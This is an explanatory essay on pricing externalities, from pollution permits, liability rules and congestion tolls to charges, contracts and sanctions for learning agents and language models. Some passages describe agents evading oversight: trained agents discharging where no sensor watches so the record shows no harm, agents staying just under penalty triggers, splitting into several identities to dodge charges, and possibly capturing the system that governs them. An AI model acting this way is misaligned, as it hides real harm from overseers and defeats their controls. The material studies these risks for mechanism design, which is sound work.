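About 6% of producers left the industry as soon as the rule applied to them. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed. Among the remaining firms, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest, which had enough assets to pay for clean-up, did not change theirs. Environmental violations also fell sharply, including those that threaten groundwater. The comparison covers one industry in one state, and some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving rather than becoming more careful.

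In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Courts in some parts of the country had already applied a similar standard, so the decision changed little there. Subsidiaries of newly protected parents increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to subsidiaries in those places. They invested less in pollution control but did not produce more. The emissions figures come from the plants' own reports to the government, so the estimate also depends on both groups being equally honest.

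Together, the two studies are strong evidence that liability works only to the extent that somebody can pay. They also show that liability can be extended by requiring a financial guarantee in advance or by charging the company that controls the polluter.

### Prices below the damage

Most of the charges and permits in these studies cost less than later estimates of the harm. Sulphur dioxide is the clearest example. Chan and colleagues report that $2.1 billion equals 1.8% of the health damage from the regulated plants' emissions in 2002, which implies total damage of about $117 billion. The plants emitted roughly 10 million tons, so the average damage was more than $11,000 per ton. A one-ton permit sold for $273 at the government's 2004 auction.

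The cap was too loose by this measure because Congress had not based it on the damage. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that no credible estimates of the benefits at different caps were available. Congress chose a level just below the point where further reductions were expected to become much more expensive. That level would also satisfy environmental groups and fulfill a presidential campaign promise. The cap was meant to protect forests and lakes from acid rain, but over 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles. Researchers understood the harm from these particles much better a decade later.

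The law did not allow the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten the cap in response to this evidence. In 2005, the agency tried to do so through a separate rule that would have required plants in many eastern states to use three permits per ton instead of one. Permit prices rose above $1,200. In 2008, a court struck down the rule, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Regulators then replaced most trading between states with separate limits for each state, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents.

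Other rules now determined how much most plants could emit, so hardly anyone needed the permits. A planner who read the permit price as the value of cutting another ton would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

Estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide have also risen. In 2010, the US government's central estimate was about $21 per ton, close to the average EU permit price in the studies that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate was about $190 per ton. Some of the increase reflects inflation and a later year of emissions, but most comes from newer research on climate damage and a lower discount rate. A price set at the 2010 estimate would cover about a ninth of the damage estimated in 2023.

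Politics can lower a price even when the estimate doesn't change. New York's plan sets the daily toll for a car at $15, but the toll started at $9 and will not reach $15 until 2031.

### Harm that differs by place

In the sulphur dioxide market, a permit covered one ton emitted anywhere in the country, but a ton does more harm when the wind carries it towards a large city. To measure the effect of trading, Chan and colleagues compared plants' actual emissions in 2002 with what they would have emitted if each had used only its own permits, including any it had saved. They found that trading increased health damage by $2.1 billion. Sellers were more likely to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers were in the Midwest and the East.

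These figures do not show that trading did more harm than good, because the $2.1 billion covers all the plants in the market, while the $200 million cost saving covers only 761 generating units and uses a different comparison. For those units, estimated health damage was slightly lower with trading than under a uniform standard. The estimates also depend on a model of how particles spread and on valuing a life at $6 million.

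In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), Muller and Mendelsohn proposed setting the ratio at which permits trade by the damage from each source. Suppose a western plant can cut a ton for $100 and an eastern plant for $300, while a ton does $1,000 of harm in the West and $3,000 in the East. If permits trade one for one and the eastern plant buys one from the western plant, they save $200 between them but add $2,000 of harm. At a ratio of three to one, the eastern plant needs three western permits to emit one more ton. The western plant would have to spend $300 to cut three tons, which is all the eastern plant would save, so neither gains from the trade. They would gain only if cutting a ton cost more than three times as much in the East as in the West.

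Harm also varies from road to road in New York. Removing a few cars can speed up traffic a lot on a nearly jammed road but may do little on a quieter or completely jammed one. The toll reduced traffic density by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but Cook and colleagues found that speeds increased by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge. A toll equal to the marginal damage would therefore differ between the two entrances and change through the day.

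The toll also charges different amounts for similar trips. In *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) calculated what different travellers pay per trip at the current rates.

| Traveller | Charge per trip |
|---|---|
| Commuter driving in and out once | $4.50 |
| Passenger in a car ordered through an app | $1.50 |
| Taxi passenger | $0.75 |

Taxis and app-based cars make up about half of the traffic in the zone and private cars about a third. If the toll removed a fifth of the private cars and no other vehicles, traffic would fall by only about 7%. Taxis also spend about half their time driving without a passenger, so a taxi trip causes more congestion than its length suggests.

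Ostrovsky and Yang propose charging commercial vehicles for each trip or mile, which their operators already record. They would keep the daily charge for private cars, because most of these drive in, park and drive out. State law also forbids charging a passenger car more than once a day for entering the zone. Their scheme would be less exact than charging every vehicle for the delay it causes at each moment, but the city would not have to track every driver.

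### Activity that moves outside the scheme

A charge can also push harm to places the charge does not cover, as a US pollution limit did in the 1970s. The government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air near power plants, and electricity companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The air nearby became cleaner, but Schmalensee and Stavins note that the sulphur came down as acid rain and particles tens or hundreds of miles away.

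The usual worry about a carbon price is that factories will buy energy-intensive parts from countries without one. Such a shift would also distort studies that compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. If a regulated firm cut its emissions by 7 tons by passing work to an unregulated firm in the study, the second firm's emissions would rise by 7 tons. Subtracting the second firm's change from the first's would suggest a reduction of 14 tons, although total emissions had not changed.

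Colmer and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that regulated firms did not import more inputs, import inputs that took more carbon to make, or switch to buying more electricity. Their output also held steady, so the reductions were probably real. However, the average price in that market was low and firms received most of their permits free, so the result does not rule out relocation at higher prices.

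The effect of road tolls on traffic outside the tolled area varies by city. Cook and colleagues cite studies that found less traffic on the free roads leading into central London after the city introduced a charge, but more traffic on roads that drivers could use to avoid central Milan. In New York, their early results showed that speeds rose on most roads outside the toll zone but fell by 2.5% on roads in the Bronx. Chikish and colleagues found little sign that traffic had moved to neighboring areas.

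Drivers can also change when they travel. The toll falls by 75% overnight, and a vehicle pays according to when it enters, so a delivery truck that arrives before 5 a.m. can pay the night rate and drive around the zone all day. *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing* (Pandit, 2025) used data on visits to businesses and found a 5.75% shift in activity around 5 a.m. on weekdays, but no effect at the other times when the rate changes. This is weak evidence by itself, because the rate changes at four different times over the week. If the four tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 19% of such studies would produce at least one.

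### From firms to trained agents

Trained agents are likely to find gaps like these faster than firms do. Suppose the lake's planner charges 7 for each unit of waste but has a sensor on only one shore, and the factories can discharge on the other shore at an extra cost of 1 per unit. Agent 1 then chooses the level where 12 − x₁ = 1, which is 11, and agent 2 chooses the level where 9 − x₂ = 1, which is 8.

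| | No charge | Charge on one shore | Charge on all waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activity | 21 | 19 | 7 |
| Harm the sensor records | 220.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Actual harm | 220.5 | 180.5 | 24.5 |
| Welfare | −108 | −88 | 39 |

The figures in the first and last columns apply only if the factories use the shore with the sensor. If the charge covers only that shore and the factories all move to the other, the training record would show no harm and no payments, just as it would if they had all switched to a harmless alternative. Power companies needed years to design and build their chimneys, but an agent that explores during training can find the other shore within a few episodes, and the charge then rewards it for staying there. A designer should therefore measure total harm separately from the quantity that determines the charge.

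The evidence on location also applies to reward design, although the problem is easier to solve in a simulator. A regulator may accept one price for a whole country or city because it can't observe every source or track every car. A designer can often calculate the harm from each action in each state and use a difference charge instead of a uniform price. The fishing evidence suggests checking that the total is effectively capped before working out how to divide it well.

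A limit on the size of penalties shields agents from the full penalty for large harms, as bankruptcy shields firms. Charging agents for expected harm avoids this problem, as the Texas bonds did, because the charge applies before any accident.

The size of these effects does not carry over to learning agents. A 7% or 10% fall in emissions depends on what it cost particular firms to pollute less. A flat charge per apple in Harvest either leaves the best policy unchanged or stops the harvest altogether. There is also no reason to expect agents to respond three times as strongly to a tax as to an equal change in price, because the two have the same effect on an agent that learns only from its total reward.

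Firms' investments also make their responses last longer. A factory that has bought an efficient furnace will probably keep using it even if the permit price falls. An agent has no such equipment unless the environment provides it, so it can return to its old behaviour if training continues after the designer removes a charge.

Companies can lobby for a lower price, sue the regulator or persuade politicians to give them permits. Agents can't do this to a fixed reward program, but they can influence a planner that bases future charges or permits on their behaviour, so allocating permits by past pollution encourages them to pollute. Even without politics, the designer's estimate of the harm can be wrong. When Congress capped emissions to reduce acid rain, it overlooked most of the harm they caused and left the regulator unable to tighten the cap. A designer can avoid being locked in like this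 by keeping the power to revise the charge.

The designer's largest advantage is that they can run the same environment with and without the charge. Andersson could only compare Sweden with 14 other countries. A designer can train a hundred groups of agents under each condition, with the same starting states and different random seeds, and measure the difference directly. This removes the doubts about railways, recessions and poorly matched firms. But the results only show what the charge does in the simulator, and they miss any harm the simulator leaves out.

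## Agents that the designer does not train

A penalty in a training reward changes an agent even if nobody pays, because the learning algorithm moves the agent towards whatever earns more reward. A planner can't set the training reward of agents that other people built and deployed. It can only demand a payment or impose a rule, and a payment works only if it counts in the agent's objective or matters to the owner.

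Suppose outside companies' agents run the two factories in the lake example, and the planner charges 7 per unit. If agent 1's instructions tell it to earn as much as possible after charges, it runs at 5 and its owner keeps 12.5. If the instructions mention only the factory's benefits, it runs at 12, which earns the owner 72 but costs 84 in charges. That loss gives the owner a reason to rewrite the instructions, so the charge can still work, but only once someone who can change the agent has to pay it. The charge has no effect if the planner can't find the owner or the owner has no money.

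Real payments also bring back problems that a training reward avoids. The factories pay more than the harm they cause, and somebody has to receive the surplus. An owner can withdraw its agent or move it somewhere without charges.

### Contracts between agents

Agents can also agree to charge one another, much as Coase's rancher and farmer strike a bargain. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a contract stage to the start of a Markov game:

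1. One agent proposes a contract, which moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always add up to zero, and the contract can include a payment on signing.
2. Every agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection means that they play the original game.
3. If all accept, they play with the transfers added to their rewards. They can still choose any action, but they can't avoid the transfers.

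In the prisoner's dilemma used to analyse LIO, each player gets −2 if both defect and −1 if both cooperate. A contract could make a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3. This makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because without it they would both defect and get −2.

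The main theorem covers games in which every agent sees the full state. If the proposer can choose any transfers up to a high enough limit, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response from every state, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The argument is as follows:

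- No agent accepts a contract that leaves it worse off than playing without one.
- The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total reward, minus what the others would get without a contract.
- A contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint plan, with the right payments on signing, gives the proposer exactly this amount.
- The proposer therefore offers such a contract, and everyone follows the plan.

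The proposer keeps the whole gain. When the two factories each suffer half the harm and act without a contract, agent 1 ends with 30.7 and agent 2 with −0.8.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 30.7 | −0.8 | 29.8 |
| Agent 1 proposes | 39.8 | −0.8 | 39 |
| Agent 2 proposes | 30.7 | 8.3 | 39 |

Letting more than one agent propose does not solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the equilibrium may then fall short of the highest possible total welfare. They suggest limiting the size of the transfers, but this limit may also lower welfare.

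The theorem includes only the rewards of agents in the game. If the harm falls on the people around the lake, the factories already maximize their combined earnings at levels of 12 and 9, so no contract between them would reduce the pollution. Someone would have to represent the lake's users, and unless the users had a prior right to clean water, they would have to pay the factories to cut back.

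Fining the right agent under a contract generally requires observing the state and every agent's action. The states before and after each step are enough if any departure from the plan leads to a state that reveals who departed. In Harvest, for example, an agent standing where an apple used to be has probably taken it.

### Contracts in Harvest and Cleanup

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight learning agents. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

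- **Harvest.** An agent that takes an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of five pays up to 10, which the other agents share equally.
- **Cleanup.** The other agents pay up to 0.2 for each piece of waste that an agent removes.
- **Emergency Merge.** An ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, while the cars ahead of it lose 1. The ambulance pays cars that let it pass, and cars that stay ahead pay the ambulance.

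Standard reinforcement learning did poorly in the more complex games, probably because agents settled on a contract before they had learned how to act under it. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. Agents first learned to act under random contracts. The researchers then froze that behaviour and trained the agents to choose which contracts to propose and accept.

With this training, contracts produced higher total rewards than selfish learning in all three games, except in Harvest with two agents, where the map had room for both. Contracts also produced higher totals than letting agents give each other reward without a binding agreement. In nearly every case, they at least matched a single controller that chose everyone's actions.

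The Harvest contract already specifies which apples are harmful to take, and the researchers removed the time-out beam. The results therefore show that selfish learners can agree on a price for a known harm, but not that they can identify the harm themselves.

### Contracts between language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use contracts without further training. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points in four small games, among them a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The players each proposed a contract, voted on the proposals, and then played under the winning one.

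The researchers compared contracts with three other ways to support cooperation. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, or let a mediator with a published plan act for them. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column gives results from a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

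| Method | Average gain, all models equally common | Average gain after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partner's record, with or without earlier partners' records | 23–32% | – |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population, but the gains were unequal. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% and GPT-4o earned 45%. A score above 100% is possible because contracts move points between players.

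Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support full cooperation, but under their voting procedure, everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium. Contracts are also easy to use in their games, because each game lasts one round and has few actions, and its rules enforce every payment.

### Language models sharing a resource

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tested language models on harder problems of this kind, including the fishery described earlier. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, but they did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example of five agents limiting their catch without discussion. Each judged that the lake was shared and asked for 10 tons in the first month, and together their requests equaled exactly what the lake could replace.

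*Kant-Q* builds the same idea into a learning rule for simple Q-learning agents, which are not language models. After each step, an agent finds out whether everyone took the same action, and it updates its estimates only if they did. It therefore learns the value of each action when everyone takes it, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 such agents kept the fish stock from collapsing and caught equal amounts, with no charge or quota.

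The method in *Kant-Q* needs an observer who sees every action. Large groups also need to coordinate their exploration, because 200 agents choosing at random between two actions would all pick the same one about once in 2¹⁹⁹ tries. *Kant-Q* acknowledges that an owner could gain by entering a different agent that takes more than its share. The method therefore suits copies of one system better than agents with competing owners.

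*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied when language models start to deplete a resource. Four copies of one model each managed a household with solar power, a battery and access to a shared energy reserve. Each was told to keep its own electricity running. The copies could reduce their demand or add energy to the reserve, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others took.

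The reserve refilled fastest at an intermediate level, and the researchers varied this maximum refill rate. With all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3), the average reserve stayed at or above that level as long as total demand did not exceed the maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the reserve could permanently supply only about 83% of demand. Over the first 12 rounds, the agents requested 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum refill rate, and the average reserve fell below the intermediate level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents later faced more shortages, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

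Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if their discount factor were 0.95, at which a loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the language models' behavior. The models acted more like selfish agents that care much less about the future.

The right charge depends on how much an agent values the future. A patient agent already counts its own share of a future loss that all four agents bear, so the charge should cover only the rest. An agent that ignores the future entirely should be charged for the whole loss when it takes the energy. The experiment had no charges, so it does not show whether these models would respond to them.

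### Fines and sanctions on language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models fine and reward each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions each received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or fining other members. One token bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. If everyone joined that group, each would earn 52 tokens by contributing fully and 40 by contributing nothing.

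Spending a few tokens on fines could have made free-riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them receives 4.6 fewer from the pot, so it gains 15.4 by free-riding. If each of the other six spent one token on fining that agent, it would lose 18. But each of the six does better if the others spend the tokens.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Fines per reward |
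|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The language models gave more rewards than fines, while people did the opposite. Models trained to reason before answering contributed less, and o1-mini's agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of their decisions. The result for o3-mini at high reasoning comes from a single run.

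The agents chose their own groups, so these figures do not show that sanctions caused the cooperation. Their instructions also did not include maximising their tokens, so a fine may have mattered little to some of them. Tewolde and colleagues ran games where the instructions did set that goal, and newer models nearly always defected without a contract or similar arrangement, whether or not they used reasoning.

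Other experiments let agents make the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine large catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. The agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them, so a severe sanction may go unused even when it is available.

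*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gives language-model agents a shared resource and lets each one decide when to punish the others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the GovSim fishery to test norms based on a United Nations code for responsible fishing, including honest reporting of catches. Researchers have tried fines, rewards, contracts and exclusion on language models, but none of these experiments tests a charge equal to the marginal damage or a market in permits.

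### Proposals to charge deployed agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind consider how to govern large numbers of agents that trade with each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat externalities, such as the carbon footprint of running agents and the local effects of their actions, as "bads" that a fair system has to distribute along with the goods. Their main tool for distribution is an auction in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency. They suggest revoking the credentials of agents that break the rules and excluding those agents from the network.

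*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes charging agents that use a disproportionate amount of computing power, pollute shared information or add to the risk of a wider failure. It calls this a form of Pigouvian tax.

One proposal uses the example of a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The database would charge a fee for each new entry based on how closely it resembles verified ones. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable one.

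This fee is easy to calculate, but similarity only approximates the harm, which also depends on how many searches the entry will affect and how long it stays in the database. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful, as when a second source confirms a fact. An agent could also avoid the fee by rewording a useless entry until it no longer resembled the others.

They also suggest a very small tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage spam and rapid automated bargaining. A flat tax is the same for useful and harmful messages. At 1 cent per message, it would stop a harmless message worth half a cent to its sender, but not one that earns its sender 2 cents and does 10 cents of harm.

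For high-risk tasks, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Like the Texas oil-well bonds, the bond guarantees that some money is available to pay for harm. It has to be larger than the harm if the overseer sometimes fails to identify the agent responsible.

Insurance could cover larger losses, with premiums that depend on risk. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that private insurers may be unable to cover the system-wide side effects of very capable AI.

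Tomašev and colleagues also propose limits on quantity. If an agent or group suddenly takes up too much computing power, the market could impose a strict quota or pause its activity. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and they report no experiments.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discuss taxes and permits for AI companies. These have a different target, such as data centres' electricity use or the computation needed to run models.

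### Identity

An owner can run many copies of an agent or register one agent under several names. Under a flat price per unit, the owner's total bill stays the same, but other methods are vulnerable. If the planner divides a cap of 7 equally among registered names, and agent 1 registers under three names while agent 2 registers under one, agent 1 gets 5.25 instead of 3.5.

An agent can eliminate its difference charge by acting under several names. In the dumping example, an agent that dumps three loads under one name owes 30. If it dumps them under three names, each name owes nothing, just as each of three separate agents would owe nothing.

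In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those that other agents create, an identifier that it can't forge and that is tied to a verified legal owner. The planner could then add up everything an owner's agents do before calculating the charge. For benefits meant for individual people, they discuss proof that each account belongs to a different real person, such as an iris scan.

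These measures work only if agents can't do business without registering. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. Even then, an owner could set up several companies, so the planner would also need to know who controls them.

### Measurement

Harm is hard to trace to particular actions when many agents contribute to a result, and *Distributional AGI Safety* describes this as difficult even for a single agent. The paper proposes tamper-proof records of what agents do, but in tests on failed tasks, a complete record often did not reveal which step was at fault. The paper also points out that the law can hold a company responsible without identifying the employee who made the mistake. Charging a whole group of agents in the same way would avoid having to divide the harm between them, as long as the group had an owner who could pay.

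Agents may also learn to stay just below whatever level triggers a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the triggers secret and changing them over time, as in a financial audit. This conflicts with the purpose of a corrective charge, because an agent can't weigh a charge it can't predict. To avoid this conflict, a designer could publish the charge for each kind of harm but keep the timing and methods of inspections secret.

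### Who sets the charge

Someone has to choose the prices, keep the register and decide when an agent loses its bond. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture this system and disable it or turn it against others. Training an AI planner to set the charges would not remove this risk, because someone would still choose its objective and control its data.

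One proposal is to have several independent bodies monitor the market, with the authority to investigate and intervene. Its proponents accept that this leaves a tension between central control, which makes rules easier to enforce, and decentralisation, which makes capture less damaging. Contracts do not need a central price, but someone must still enforce them, and they protect only those who have a say in the agreement.

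Competition between markets could also push charges down. An operator that earns a fee on every transaction has a reason to keep charges low to attract agents, especially when the harm falls on people outside its market. Careful agents may also lose business if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose common international standards so that owners can't escape the rules by moving their agents to another country.
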